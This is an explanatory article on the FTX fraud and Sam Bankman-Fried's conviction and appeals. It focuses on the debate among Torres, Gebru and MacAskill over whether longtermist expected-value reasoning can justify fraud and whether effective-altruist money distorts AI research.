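# Torres and Gebru on the FTX collapse as an indictment of longtermism

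## Bankman-Fried, effective altruism and the fraud at FTX

FTX was an exchange where people bought, sold and stored cryptocurrencies such as bitcoin. It failed in November 2022, when customers rushed to withdraw their money and FTX could not pay them. A year later, a New York jury convicted its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, of fraud. He had also been a leading funder of effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the ways to do the most good and act on them. Some of his money funded work on the dangers of advanced AI. Because of his ties to the movement, the collapse started an argument about ethics as well as a criminal case.

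Émile P. Torres, a philosopher who writes on human extinction and once belonged to effective altruism's longtermist wing, argued that longtermist ethics can justify fraud like that at FTX. Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who co-led Google's ethical AI team before founding the Distributed AI Research Institute, argued that money from the same donors was steering AI research in a harmful direction. William MacAskill, an Oxford philosopher who helped found effective altruism and had known Bankman-Fried for a decade, replied that the fraud betrayed the movement's philosophy.

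### The ideas

Effective altruists believe that one way of helping can do far more good than another at the same cost, so donors should compare their options before giving. They have mostly funded global health, the welfare of farmed animals and the prevention of global catastrophes. MacAskill co-founded the Centre for Effective Altruism, Giving What We Can, which asks people to pledge part of their income, and 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice. Together these groups had moved more than $300 million to charities by April 2024, according to the notes to Clearer Thinking's *What should the Effective Altruism movement learn from the SBF / FTX scandal?* (2024), a podcast episode in which MacAskill discussed FTX at length with the host, Spencer Greenberg.

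One early piece of career advice was earning to give, which means taking a high-paying job to donate much of the income. A trader who gives away half of a large salary can pay for several charity workers, rather than adding only one by joining a charity.

Much of this reasoning resembles utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one that produces the most total wellbeing. Utilitarianism is a form of consequentialism, which holds that only the results of an act make it right or wrong. Since nobody knows the results in advance, consequentialists often estimate an act's expected value by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the products. A project with one chance in a thousand of saving a million lives has an expected value of a thousand lives, so it ranks above a project that is certain to save five hundred.

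Longtermism is the view that effects on the far future are among the most important considerations in deciding what to do now. The argument for it relies heavily on the number of people who may yet live. If the future could hold a trillion people, lowering the chance of extinction by one in a million would be worth a million lives in expectation, more than most charities could hope to save today. This is why longtermists are interested in existential risks, which are risks of human extinction or of permanently losing most of humanity's potential. Common examples are engineered pandemics, nuclear war and advanced AI. Longtermist donors have funded a good deal of AI safety, the research and policy work meant to prevent a catastrophe from advanced AI.

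### From a lunch in 2012 to the Future Fund

In 2012 MacAskill, who had recently set up 80,000 Hours, was touring universities to talk about careers. Before a talk at Harvard or MIT (he no longer remembers which), he had lunch with Bankman-Fried, who studied physics at MIT. Somebody had put them in touch because Bankman-Fried was active on an online forum about utilitarian ethics. Bankman-Fried told him that his parents, both law professors at Stanford, were consequentialists or close to it and had raised him that way. MacAskill had never heard of such an upbringing. Bankman-Fried was considering earning to give, politics and journalism. Animals were the cause he cared about most, and he had campaigned a fair amount for veganism.

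About six months later they met again at a vegan conference, and by then Bankman-Fried had an internship at the trading firm Jane Street. This impressed MacAskill, who was used to audiences that agreed with him and then changed nothing. MacAskill guesses that Bankman-Fried gave away about half of his income once he was working there. Most of it went to reducing animal suffering in factory farms, and some went to organisations that promoted effective altruism, probably including MacAskill's own. MacAskill has an obvious stake in how this story sounds, but he admits that he was Bankman-Fried's first in-person contact with the movement.

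Bankman-Fried and a few others then founded Alameda Research, in 2017 according to YesPress' *Sam Bankman-Fried and the price of being believed* (2026). Alameda traded cryptocurrency and built its business on arbitrage, buying a coin on one market and selling it at a higher price on another. A management dispute drove out part of the early staff, but the firm recovered, and in 2019 Bankman-Fried launched FTX. Alameda traded for its own profit, whereas FTX ran a marketplace for other traders and held their money. By the end of 2021 investors valued FTX at $40 billion, and Sequoia and BlackRock were among its backers.

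MacAskill had lost touch with Bankman-Fried during 2020. He got back in contact in early 2021, when the size of Bankman-Fried's fortune became public, mainly to ask whether he still planned to give it away. Bankman-Fried said that he did, and that he would give away essentially all of it, though probably not for some years. By the end of 2021 he had moved the schedule forward. He had put Nick Beckstead, a philosopher who had worked with MacAskill for many years, in charge of his foundation, and he talked of giving about $100 million over the next year and many billions later. From about January 2022 MacAskill advised the foundation, part-time and unpaid.

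MacAskill told Clearer Thinking that his advice was mostly about strategy: which projects to run, whom to hire and how fast, and how much to spend on AI compared with pandemics or nuclear war. He also influenced the name. Bankman-Fried wanted to call everything the FTX Foundation, but MacAskill thought it was a mistake to tie a charity to any company, especially a crypto company, and pushed for a separate brand. This led to the Future Fund, the branch of the foundation that made grants to reduce existential risks and improve the long-term future, though the name that stuck was "FTX Future Fund".

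### How the fraud worked

A bank lends out most of its deposits, and its depositors know this. If they all want their money at once, the bank can fail even though its loans are sound, because it cannot call in thirty-year mortgages on demand. An exchange should not have this problem, because its business is to hold what customers deposit and charge fees when they trade. If a thousand customers have each left $1,000, the exchange should have $1 million in custody and be able to return all of it, even if it may lose its business as a result. Bankman-Fried had assured people on Twitter that FTX did not lend out deposits as a bank does.

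*Samuel Bankman-Fried Sentenced To 25 Years In Prison*, a release by the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York, describes the fraud, drawing on the indictment and the trial evidence. Bankman-Fried repeatedly and falsely told customers, investors and the public that FTX kept deposits safe, held them apart from the company's own assets and would not use them. He also falsely said that Alameda received no special treatment on the exchange. On his instructions, colleagues altered FTX's code so that Alameda could withdraw effectively unlimited amounts of cryptocurrency. Alameda also used customers' dollars, and Bankman-Fried made false statements to financial institutions to hide it.

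Billions of dollars left FTX in this way between 2019 and 2022. Some repaid loans that Alameda owed to outside lenders, and Bankman-Fried spent more on investments, real estate and donations to candidates of both parties. To keep this going, Alameda gave its lenders false financial statements, FTX showed its investors inflated revenues and profits, and Bankman-Fried backdated contracts to hide what he had done. Prosecutors put the sums taken at more than $8 billion from customers, $1.7 billion from investors in FTX and $1.3 billion from lenders to Alameda.

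FTX could pay withdrawals from other customers' deposits as long as only a few people wanted their money on any given day. In early November 2022, Alameda's balance sheet leaked to the press. Much of what the firm counted as its assets turned out to be FTT, a token that FTX had created. Customers lost confidence and began to withdraw their money in large numbers.

Bankman-Fried described the next few days in his trial testimony, published in the Sam Bankman-Fried Case Archive, an unofficial online edition of the transcript, as *Samuel Bankman-Fried — Direct/Cross (Part 4)*. Late on 7 November and early on the 8th, he approached Changpeng Zhao, the head of the rival exchange Binance, about buying FTX. Binance signed a letter of intent later that day and pulled out about a day afterwards. FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November.

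Bankman-Fried agrees that the money was missing but denies that he stole it. He admitted failures of risk management in his trial testimony, and said that the size of Alameda's debt to FTX, $8 billion, had surprised him (Sam Bankman-Fried Case Archive, *Samuel Bankman-Fried — Direct (Part 2)*). Prosecutors responded by comparing his public assurances with his private messages and the evidence on Alameda's credit line. He has not changed his position since. In October 2026 he told *The Economist* from a federal prison in Lompoc, California, that the collapse had been "a run on the bank", according to EconoTimes' *Bankman-Fried's $11.02 Billion Forfeiture Stands Apart From FTX Payouts* (2026). That describes the last week well enough but doesn't explain the missing money, because a run can only break an exchange that has already parted with its customers' deposits.

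### Verdict, repayment and appeals

MacAskill said more than a million people could not withdraw their money from FTX, some of whom had most of their life savings on the exchange. ArcaMax's syndicated news story *FTX founder Sam Bankman-Fried sentenced to 25 years in prison* puts the number of victims in the hundreds of thousands.

Two of Bankman-Fried's closest colleagues pleaded guilty to fraud soon after the bankruptcy: Caroline Ellison, who had run Alameda, and Gary Wang, a co-founder of FTX. Nishad Singh, FTX's head of engineering, did the same a little later. Bankman-Fried went to trial on 3 October 2023. His lawyers argued that he had acted in good faith while two legitimate businesses failed in a severe market downturn. The jury heard 21 witnesses, according to the Sam Bankman-Fried Case Archive, and found him guilty on all seven counts on 2 November. Two counts were for wire fraud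 and two for conspiracy to commit it. The other three were for conspiracy to commit securities fraud, commodities fraud and money laundering.

On 28 March 2024 Judge Lewis Kaplan sentenced Bankman-Fried to 25 years in prison and ordered him to forfeit about $11 billion. JURIST reported in *FTX founder Sam Bankman-Fried sentenced to 25 years prison* that prosecutors had asked for 40 years and the defence for five or six. Under federal rules he will probably serve more than 21 years. Kaplan said the sentence was partly meant to disable him, given the risk "that this man will be in a position to do something very bad".

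Many customers have since got money back. FTX's bankruptcy estate has paid in rounds. It paid $2.2 billion in March 2026, according to The Block's *FTX to distribute roughly $900 million to creditors* (2026), and FTX (2026) scheduled a fifth round of about $900 million for 31 July. That round brings customers whose claims the estate has accepted to 105% of what FTX owed them.

The percentage makes the repayment look more generous than it is, because the bankruptcy court's procedures value each claim at the dollar price of the customer's coins on 11 November 2022, and prices later rose. At 105%, a customer whose coins were worth $10,000 that day receives $10,500 in cash. If the coins have since tripled in price, keeping them would have left the customer with $30,000. Some customers objected for this reason, and also because they wanted cryptocurrency rather than cash. EconoTimes pointed out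 that not everyone has received a payment, because the estate is still working through disputed claims.

The repayments also bear on Bankman-Fried's defence that he could have made customers whole. On 12 June 2026 the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, rejected his appeal and upheld the conviction, the sentence and the forfeiture. According to Law360's *2nd Circ. Backs Bankman-Fried's 25-Year Fraud Conviction*, the opinion said that this argument did not matter given the evidence of his role in the fraud. Hoffman (2026), in *Sam Bankman-Fried's Pardon Desperation Deepens as Second Circuit Denies Appeal*, reports that the judges were unanimous and called the evidence "conservatively stated, robust". A customer who hands over money because of a lie about where it will go has been defrauded, even if somebody pays the money back four years later.

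The appeals court rejected Bankman-Fried's bid for a new trial, McGreevy (2026) reported in *Convicted crypto fraudster seeking Trump pardon loses bid*. On 10 September 2026 he petitioned the Supreme Court. According to Law360's *Bankman-Fried Asks Justices To Review His Fraud Conviction*, he asked it to decide whether prosecutors in a case like his may show the jury what the victims lost, and whether a forfeiture as large as his is constitutional. The government's response was due on 16 November, and in late October the court's docket showed no date for a decision on whether to take the case.

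He has also asked for a presidential pardon. Grinstein's *Sam Bankman-Fried applies for pardon* (2026) reported that the application appeared in the Justice Department's database in June 2026. The same week, ABC News' *Sam Bankman-Fried loses appeal of fraud conviction in FTX case* (2026) reported that his appeal had failed. By late autumn, no answer to the pardon request had been made public.

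## What Torres and Gebru argued

Torres published an essay about FTX in the online magazine *Salon* on 20 November 2022, nine days after the bankruptcy filing and before prosecutors had charged Bankman-Fried. Gebru published an article in *Wired* ten days later. Although the two have since written a paper together, these articles make different claims. Torres's claim is about what longtermist reasoning can excuse, while Gebru's is about who funds AI research. Gebru's claim would hold even if Bankman-Fried had earned all his money honestly.

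### Present suffering and future people

In *What the Sam Bankman-Fried debacle can teach us about "longtermism"*, Torres (2022) began by separating moderate longtermism from radical longtermism. On the moderate view, the far future is one important consideration among several. MacAskill defended this view in *What We Owe the Future*, published a few months before FTX collapsed. Torres used "radical longtermism" for the stronger view that effects on the far future outweigh nearly everything else. Torres found this view in papers by the philosopher Nick Bostrom and in the doctoral thesis of Nick Beckstead, whom Bankman-Fried later put in charge of his foundation. MacAskill has said that he is most sympathetic to the stronger view, and Torres concluded that MacAskill toned it down in the book for marketing reasons.

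Radical longtermists imagine descendants who colonise space and run computer simulations full of happy digital people. Bostrom estimated that there could be 10⁵⁸ of these people. MacAskill and Hilary Greaves, another Oxford philosopher, estimated 10⁴⁵ for the Milky Way alone. Torres argued that this vision becomes dangerous when people combine it with the utilitarian habit of judging acts by their results. Torres estimated that at least 70 percent of effective altruists are utilitarians.

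Torres argued, mostly by quoting longtermists, that one danger of longtermism is that it makes present suffering seem almost insignificant. Bostrom wrote in 2013 that altruism is too scarce to "fritter it away" on "feel-good projects of suboptimal efficacy". Elsewhere he called the worst catastrophes in history, including the world wars, "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life". Greaves said in an interview that even a tiny cut in the probability of extinction could be worth far more, in expectation, than the best work on global poverty. Beckstead argued that saving a life in a rich country may be substantially more important than saving one in a poor country, other things being equal. He reasoned that rich countries innovate more and their workers produce more, so saving a life there has larger effects on everybody else.

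The quotations are good evidence of how these writers rank causes, but weaker evidence that they are indifferent to the people who lose out. Greaves also said there was a clear case for moving money from the rich world to the global poor, before adding that something else might be even better. In practice, large donors have not followed the ranking strictly. In *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, a reply to Torres whose title plays on Torres and Gebru's label for a group of movements, Ozy Brennan pointed out that funders such as Open Philanthropy split their money between present and future people. Brennan compared this to picking the low apples from many trees rather than stripping the tree that has the most.

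### How the numbers could justify harm

Torres's essay also warned that a vast future good could seem to justify almost any harm now, which is the danger that bears on fraud. Torres took the clearest example from Olle Häggström, a mathematician who is generally sympathetic to longtermism. In Häggström's scenario, the head of the CIA tells the US president that a lunatic somewhere in Germany is building a doomsday weapon and has a one-in-a-million chance of wiping out humanity with it. Nobody knows who or where he is. Häggström feared that a president who took Bostrom's arithmetic literally might decide to kill everyone in Germany.

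The arithmetic depends entirely on counting people who do not exist yet. Germany has about 83 million inhabitants. If the president counts only the eight billion people alive today, a one-in-a-million chance of losing them all is equivalent to losing 8,000 lives, and the attack would be a crime that kills far more people than it could be expected to save. Once the president adds 10⁵⁸ future people, the same chance is equivalent to losing 10⁵² lives, and 83 million deaths seem small by comparison.

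Torres said that no radical longtermist was calling for anything like this, but worried that a future believer might take the texts literally in an emergency. As a precedent, Torres quoted Peter Singer, a utilitarian philosopher who considers himself an effective altruist. Singer wrote that Marx's vision of communism gave Lenin and Stalin a justification for their crimes, although Marx had never contemplated a regime that would terrorise people in his name.

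Applied to FTX, the argument runs as follows:

1. The future could hold 10⁵⁸ people, and each of them counts as much as a person alive today.
2. The right act is the one with the highest expected value.
3. Taking customers' money and spending it on existential risk would slightly raise the chance that those people get to exist.
4. No side constraint, meaning a moral rule such as "do not defraud people" that good consequences do not normally override, blocks an act that comes out ahead.
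5. Therefore it is right to take the money.

If the stolen money improves the odds by only 10⁻³⁰, which is much less than the chance of one person winning a national lottery three times in a row, the expected gain is 10⁵⁸ × 10⁻³⁰, or 10²⁸ lives. FTX's roughly one million customers lost money, not their lives, but even if the fraud had killed all of them, the expected gain would be 10²² times the loss. The improvement in the odds would have to fall to 10⁻⁵² for the gain and loss to balance, so the amount of harm the act does hardly matters to the calculation.

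The number of possible future people can't justify theft by itself, though. Someone can believe in the 10⁵⁸ people, use expected value to choose between charities, and still refuse to steal from anyone. Justifying theft also requires the premise that no side constraint, such as a rule against stealing, overrides the calculation. MacAskill's reply to the scandal appeals to such constraints. A longtermist can accept them, but a strict utilitarian can accept them only as rules of thumb. This may be why some critics of Bankman-Fried blame something broader than longtermism. David Z. Morris, in *What is TESCREALism?*, credits Torres with shaping his view of Bankman-Fried's philosophy, but also credits the investor Nic Carter, who condemns effective altruism as an outgrowth of consequentialism.

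The claim that the fraud improves the odds is shaky too. Bankman-Fried would have to allow for the chance of getting caught and discrediting the cause he was paying for. If that risk lowered the probability of survival by 10⁻³⁰, the same multiplication would give an expected loss of 10²⁸ lives.

Longtermists have also objected to arguments that rest on tiny probabilities. In the problem philosophers call Pascal's mugging, a stranger asks for your wallet and promises an astronomical reward tomorrow. However little you believe him, a big enough promise makes handing it over look like the better bet. According to Brennan, the philosophers Torres criticises generally regard such arguments as paradoxes and try to resolve them. Beckstead himself co-wrote a paper on the problem with Teruji Thomas.

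*Response to Torres' 'The Case Against Longtermism'*, which answered an earlier essay by Torres, also argues that longtermists do not need to rely on tiny probabilities. The philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe this century at one in six, and the response suggests that good policies, such as robust arms control, might reduce existential risk by 1 to 10 percent. This makes ordinary longtermist work look much more sensible, and it means fraud has to compete with honest methods that might achieve a great deal. But it does not rule out harm in principle, because a larger reduction in risk only makes the expected gain larger.

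The response's argument against mass surveillance has the same difficulty. Torres had objected to Bostrom's idea of monitoring everybody on Earth to prevent a civilisation-ending attack. The response rejects mass surveillance on the ground that states and companies pose most of the risk, so watching individuals would bring small benefits and fail a cost-benefit test. Anyone who relies on that test would have to change their mind if lone attackers became more dangerous.

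Brennan answers that human reason is fallible. If you conclude that a genocide is justified, you are far more likely to have made a mistake than to be right. Effective altruists call rejecting such a conclusion "getting off the crazy train", and Brennan admits, in a real concession to Torres, that they find it hard to name a principled place to get off. Most people in the movement do get off, but someone unusually confident in their own calculations might not.

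The essay's subheading reads "I'm not surprised that longtermism led to fraud, corruption and disaster", but in the text Torres wrote of Bankman-Fried only that the worldview "may have led him to believe" that a little fraud was acceptable. The quotations and the arithmetic support this weaker claim. To support the stronger one, Torres would have needed evidence of how Bankman-Fried reasoned when he took the money.

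### A pattern of scandals

A year later, after a jury had convicted Bankman-Fried, Torres made a different argument in Truthdig's *Fraud, Lies, Exploitation and Eugenic Fantasies*. Torres said FTX was the most spectacular case in a pattern of misconduct, and listed other scandals from the previous 18 months. One was over a racist email that Bostrom had written in 1996. Another was over a proposal within the Centre for Effective Altruism to score people on their expected value to the movement, partly by IQ. Torres also cited a memo from FTX's bankruptcy case in which an FTX Foundation official and Bankman-Fried's brother Gabriel set out a plan to buy the Pacific island nation of Nauru and build a bunker there, so that most effective altruists would survive a global catastrophe.

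The purchase of Wytham Abbey fits Torres's ethical argument best. Effective Ventures, the umbrella organisation for the Centre for Effective Altruism and 80,000 Hours, spent $18.5 million on this fifteenth-century house near Oxford to host events. Torres argued that people who treat ethics as a branch of economics can justify almost any expense by choosing the right inputs. For example, they could assume, with no way to check, that a visit to the abbey has a one in ten thousand chance of producing a trillionaire who gives away 99 percent of the fortune. The expected donation would then be $99 million, over five times the price of the house.

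Torres wrote that the movement's leaders had defended the purchase as a way to attract "the next Sam Bankman-Fried". But the quoted phrase came from a journalist at *The New Yorker*. The full sentence, which Torres quoted in a later article, is about spending "thousands of dollars" on recruitment.

Torres's other main charge was that the leaders had accepted crypto money without asking enough about it. Bankman-Fried told the *Financial Times* in May 2022 that crypto had "way more" Ponzi schemes per capita than other fields. Torres wrote that none of the leaders objected, yet after the collapse they scolded Bankman-Fried for ignoring common-sense morality. This charge is easier to support than a theory about Bankman-Fried's private reasoning, since it concerns what the leaders did in public. Still, people can take money from a business in which fraud is common without knowing that a particular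 donor is a fraud.

Truthdig says Bankman-Fried offered "an estimated $46 billion in committed funding". That can hardly be right, because investors never valued all of FTX that highly and he owned only part of it. The figure is more likely the total for all of the movement's donors.

Torres also wrote that Bankman-Fried probably wouldn't be in prison if he had never had lunch with MacAskill in 2012. This is possible, but by MacAskill's account Bankman-Fried was already considering earning to give when they met. He also worked at Jane Street before starting Alameda five years after the lunch. Brennan objects to the whole approach, arguing that every large movement includes some people who do terrible things and that effective altruists universally condemned the fraud. The condemnation counts in the movement's favour, but it came after the fraud was public and ruinous, when condemning it was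 easy.

### Gebru and the money for AI research

In *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of "AI Safety"*, Gebru used the collapse of FTX as an occasion to argue that a handful of rich donors connected to effective altruism had gained too much power over what AI researchers worked on. In her view, their money was speeding up a race to build harmful AI models, and the donors called this work safety. She did not argue that longtermism had caused the fraud.

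In a podcast interview with the journalist Gil Duran, *The real danger of AI (w/ Timnit Gebru)* (2026), Gebru described how she thinks people who fear AI come to help build it faster. In her account, billionaires who fund AI tell the public that it could bring utopia or kill everyone. She hears a "coded message" in this that they are the good guys, and that the outcome will be utopia if they control the technology and apocalypse if they don't. If several groups each believe this about themselves, each has a reason to build powerful systems before the others do.

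Donors can change a field through the work they choose to fund. A student who can get a fellowship to study extinction from AI, but not the harm that existing systems do, has a good reason to study extinction. In *The toxic ideology of longtermism*, the philosopher Alice Crary lists some of the Future Fund's commitments: $14 million to the Centre for Effective Altruism, $15 million to Longview Philanthropy, which MacAskill advised, and roughly $7 million more to things such as fellowships and prizes. These grants show a donor building up a movement's institutions. Establishing Gebru's claim about AI would also require tracing the money to particular laboratories and research programmes and asking what they would have done without it.

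Crary thinks the common critique of longtermism, that it leads people to neglect those who are suffering now, is right but incomplete. The list of grants suggests that longtermism spread with the help of salaries and prizes as well as arguments, which a purely philosophical critique leaves out. Refuting the arguments therefore might not be enough to reduce its influence.

Gebru and Torres agree that people who care mainly about extinction play down harms that fall short of it. Gebru told Duran that in 2015 she asked Elon Musk whether climate change wasn't the real existential risk. Musk answered that climate change would not kill every human, whereas AI could. Torres had quoted a similar remark by Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, as evidence that longtermists play down lesser harms. By this standard, most of the harm AI systems do to people today would also rank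 low.

### The TESCREAL paper

Gebru and Torres combined their two lines of argument in "The TESCREAL Bundle", a paper published in *First Monday* in 2024. At an event recorded in Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, Gebru said she had approached Torres because she was interested in the link between eugenics, the attempt to improve humanity by selective breeding, and the pursuit of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could match people at most tasks. Torres explained that the same names kept appearing in several movements. Spelling out every connection made the paper unmanageable, so they coined the acronym TESCREAL.

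TESCREAL stands for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Transhumanists want to enhance human bodies and minds with technology. Extropians and cosmists hope that posthuman minds will settle space, and singularitarians expect superhuman intelligence fairly soon. Rationalists, a community founded by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, try to improve how people reason.

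Gebru's institute, DAIR, says on its web page about the paper, *The TESCREAL Bundle*, that the drive to build AGI grew largely out of values with roots in eugenics. The paper also argues that developers use the language of safety to escape accountability for harmful systems. Jaiswal (2025), in a summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute also titled *The TESCREAL Bundle*, writes that billionaires, including Bankman-Fried, funded these movements and so helped to fund AGI research. Torres supplied much of the history of the ideas, and Gebru, through her concern with funding, explains how those ideas reached the laboratories. Bankman-Fried's fraud matters much less here than in *Salon*, because he appears as one donor among several.

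Brennan finds the label useful up to a point. Yudkowsky wants to halt AI research because he expects it to kill everyone, while the investor Marc Andreessen thinks delaying AI will cause deaths. An outsider might miss how many assumptions the two men share, such as that AI is among the most important technologies for the future. But Brennan complains that Torres treats anyone who holds one of the seven beliefs as if they held them all. Many effective altruists worry about AI but have no interest in becoming posthuman. American Democrats and Republicans also share many assumptions, but nobody would learn much about either party from a single name for both.

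The objection is serious for any argument about FTX. Evidence that Bankman-Fried gave money to longtermists, or that longtermists share some ideas with transhumanists, doesn't establish which of those ideas he held or whether he acted on them. The objection is less serious for Gebru's point about funding, because donors with quite different beliefs can still push research in the same direction if they all pay for work on AGI.

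### What they have said since

Torres was blunter in September, writing in *Anthropic's IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough* (2026) that effective altruism "produced Sam Bankman-Fried", without the "may have" of the *Salon* essay. The evidence was mostly familiar: the lunch with MacAskill, the advice to earn to give, and the stories about Bankman-Fried's modest life that his friends repeated while he lived in a Bahamas penthouse. Torres now worries about the AI company Anthropic, which Torres describes as basically an effective altruist organisation. Torres expects billions of dollars to flow to the movement if Anthropic sells shares to the public.

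Gebru has continued to focus on who funds AI. In a June interview for *Scientific American* (Satyanarayana 2026, *Timnit Gebru*), she called AI research "corporate-driven and sloppy". She said the most important change would be to free science from the incentives of corporations and the military, and that "the funding needs to come from a different place". In November, she talked to Duran about billionaires who back AI while warning that it could end humanity, and gave Musk, Tallinn and Peter Thiel as examples.

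Torres is looking for funding as well. In *The Overton Window Shifts Toward TESCREAL* (2026), published six days after the US midterm elections, Torres announced plans for an "anti-TESCREAL institute" that would try to influence young progressives entering Congress, and invited potential funders to get in touch.

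## MacAskill's reply and the evidence on Bankman-Fried's motives

MacAskill condemned the fraud before the *Salon* and *Wired* articles appeared. Within days of the collapse he posted a thread on Twitter, then copied it to the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's main discussion site, as *A personal statement on FTX* (2022). He had already resigned as an adviser to the Future Fund. He thought it more likely than not that FTX's leaders had used customers' deposits to bail out Alameda, and promised to apologise if new information cleared them. He wrote that if they had committed fraud, they had "entirely abandoned the principles of the effective altruism community".

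MacAskill argued that the movement had stressed honesty and respect for common-sense moral rules for years, and that a clear-thinking effective altruist should strongly oppose the idea that the ends justify the means. He cited passages in *What We Owe the Future* and in a book by Toby Ord, the Centre for Effective Altruism's guiding principles, and an essay in which Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, called maximisation "perilous". People inside and outside the movement had worried that somebody might misuse its ideas to cause harm, and MacAskill conceded that he "was probably wrong" to have thought this speculative and unlikely.

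MacAskill does not seem to have answered Torres or Gebru by name. He mentions neither in this statement, in the reflections he posted in April 2024, or in his discussion of FTX on the Clearer Thinking podcast that month. He also does not discuss Gebru's complaint about who pays for AI research, but he does address the idea behind Torres's essay, that this kind of ethics can lead somebody to fraud.

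The older writings are good evidence that the movement's leaders had told people not to do this, but not that people listened. MacAskill himself wrote that Bankman-Fried "did not listen". A fraud can violate a movement's principles even if the movement's ideas helped to cause it. Not everyone in the movement rejects ends-and-means reasoning so firmly, either. Peter Singer also defended effective altruism after the collapse, but he argued that the end sometimes does justify the means, according to the summary of his article in Project Syndicate's *Faking It, Making It, Losing It*.

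### The explanation MacAskill gave in 2024

MacAskill said little in public about FTX for the next seventeen months, then offered a theory of what had happened. Effective Ventures had hired a law firm to investigate its ties to FTX, and the lawyers did not want him to speak until they had finished.

MacAskill told Clearer Thinking that he had at first feared the trial would turn up a spreadsheet with a title like "cost-benefit analysis of fraud". He came to think there had been no "carefully calculated plan", partly because the fraud had hugely negative expected value, even for a utilitarian. Customers lost money, charities lost funding they had been counting on, and the scandal made it harder for everybody else in the movement to do good.

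This argument is weaker than it sounds because MacAskill is judging the bet after it lost. If Bankman-Fried believed that exposure would do ten times as much harm as the money would do good, he would still have expected the fraud to do more good than harm if he put the chance of exposure below one in eleven. MacAskill describes him as very arrogant and very overconfident, and such a person could easily choose a number that low. The fraud was a terrible idea, but that shows only that any calculation behind it was bad.

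MacAskill's better evidence comes from other frauds. He had read *Why They Do It*, a book on white-collar crime by Eugene Soltes of Harvard Business School. Soltes argues that people often drift into fraud with barely any thought, while everyone around them is praising them and the victims are far away and look like numbers on a screen. He rejects the views that fraudsters are simply bad apples or that they carefully weigh the gains against the chance of punishment. MacAskill found that Soltes's account matched the people he had known at FTX much better than the idea of a master plan.

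MacAskill did not clear the movement's ideas altogether. He worried about two "indirect pathways". One was moral licensing, the tendency of people who have done something good to feel entitled to do something bad, though he wasn't sure that the experiments on this hold up. Somebody who plans to give away 99 percent of a fortune might feel he has earned some leeway. The other was a habit of paying too little attention to what could go wrong.

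MacAskill put more weight on hubris and bad governance. Bankman-Fried had kept taking gambles that paid off, and MacAskill thinks success corrupted him. In *Personal reflections on FTX* (2024), MacAskill recalls that when he asked a crypto investor from outside the movement about Bankman-Fried, the investor replied, "He is a god." FTX had no functioning board, no risk department and no chief financial officer. Those gaps help to explain why nobody stopped Bankman-Fried, but they don't explain why he acted as he did. Greenberg made a similar point on the podcast, suggesting that the risk of fraud is something like a person's character multiplied by the incentives they face.

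MacAskill also gave a philosophical argument for keeping to ordinary moral rules, based on the fact that nobody can be sure which moral theory is right. He had once estimated his own confidence in utilitarianism at about 3 percent, and he was evenly split between consequentialist moral views and the rest. Anyone that unsure should take seriously the possibility that fraud is wrong whatever it achieves, and so should accept side constraints.

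Whether this answers Torres depends on how the weighing works. If a fraud would save 10²⁸ lives in expectation, as in the calculation built on Bostrom's numbers, multiplying by 3 percent still leaves 3 × 10²⁶. A theory that hardly anybody believes can then determine the verdict because its numbers are the largest. To prevent this, the constraints need a weight that does not shrink as the numbers on the other side grow. MacAskill means the constraints to hold, since his view is roughly consequentialism plus side constraints, with heavy emphasis on the long-run future, but uncertainty alone doesn't guarantee that they will.

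MacAskill's other argument applies even to someone who is certain that utilitarianism is true. Like Brennan, he thinks that a calculation recommending a grave wrong almost certainly contains a mistake, so following the rules produces better results. He found that Bankman-Fried had encountered this argument years earlier, when someone shared a Yudkowsky essay about it on Facebook. Bankman-Fried commented that the point was obvious and asked why anyone would bother to share it.

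### A bet on the whole Earth

The economist Tyler Cowen interviewed Bankman-Fried in January 2022, ten months before FTX failed, in *Sam Bankman-Fried on Arbitrage and Altruism* (Conversations with Tyler, 2022). Bankman-Fried agreed that he was a "fairly pure Benthamite utilitarian", meaning that he shared Jeremy Bentham's aim of maximising total happiness. Cowen asked whether a Benthamite should be risk-neutral about social welfare, which means caring only about the expected total, not how far the outcome might fall below it. Bankman-Fried said yes, and that he felt very strongly about it.

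Cowen then described a game with a 51 percent chance of getting a second Earth and a 49 percent chance that everything disappears, and asked whether Bankman-Fried would play it and keep playing, double or nothing. Bankman-Fried said he would, provided the two Earths were separate, since humanity might otherwise have colonised the second one anyway. He added that in real life he would want to know how anybody could be sure of the odds.

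Each round multiplies the expected number of Earths by 0.51 × 2 + 0.49 × 0, or 1.02, so a risk-neutral player always has a reason to play again. After ten rounds the expected number is 1.02¹⁰, or about 1.22 Earths. But anything is left only if the player has won all ten rounds, which would leave 1,024 Earths. The chance of that is 0.51¹⁰, or about 0.12 percent (1 in 840). After a hundred rounds the expected number is more than seven, while the chance that anyone is still alive is about 6 in 10³⁰.

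Cowen suggested that this would gamble humanity out of existence. Bankman-Fried replied that it might lead instead to "an enormously valuable existence".

The odds are favourable, so a gambler who could stake 2 percent of his money on each round would almost certainly grow richer in the long run. Staking everything every time ruins the player, but a person who looks only at expected value has no reason to stop.

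It would be unfair to condemn Bankman-Fried for his answer to a thought experiment, since philosophers accept stranger things for the sake of argument. But he also had a reason to think about money this way. Most people are cautious with money partly because a second million improves their lives less than the first. Bankman-Fried told Cowen he could see ways to spend billions of dollars a year extremely effectively. If the last billion does nearly as much good as the first, a donor can sensibly take bets that would be reckless for somebody saving for a house.

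That still doesn't permit Bankman-Fried to bet with other people's savings. Indifference to risk can explain how an honest trader loses everything, but not why Bankman-Fried lied to his customers about where their money was.

### What the court heard

Caroline Ellison's testimony may explain the lying. In October 2023 she told the jury that Bankman-Fried called himself a utilitarian and thought the only moral rule that mattered was to maximise utility. He also believed that attempts to justify rules like "don't lie" and "don't steal" on utilitarian grounds "didn't work", according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Sam Bankman-Fried thought he was above basic ethics like ‘don’t lie,’*. Ellison said this had made her more willing to lie and steal over time.

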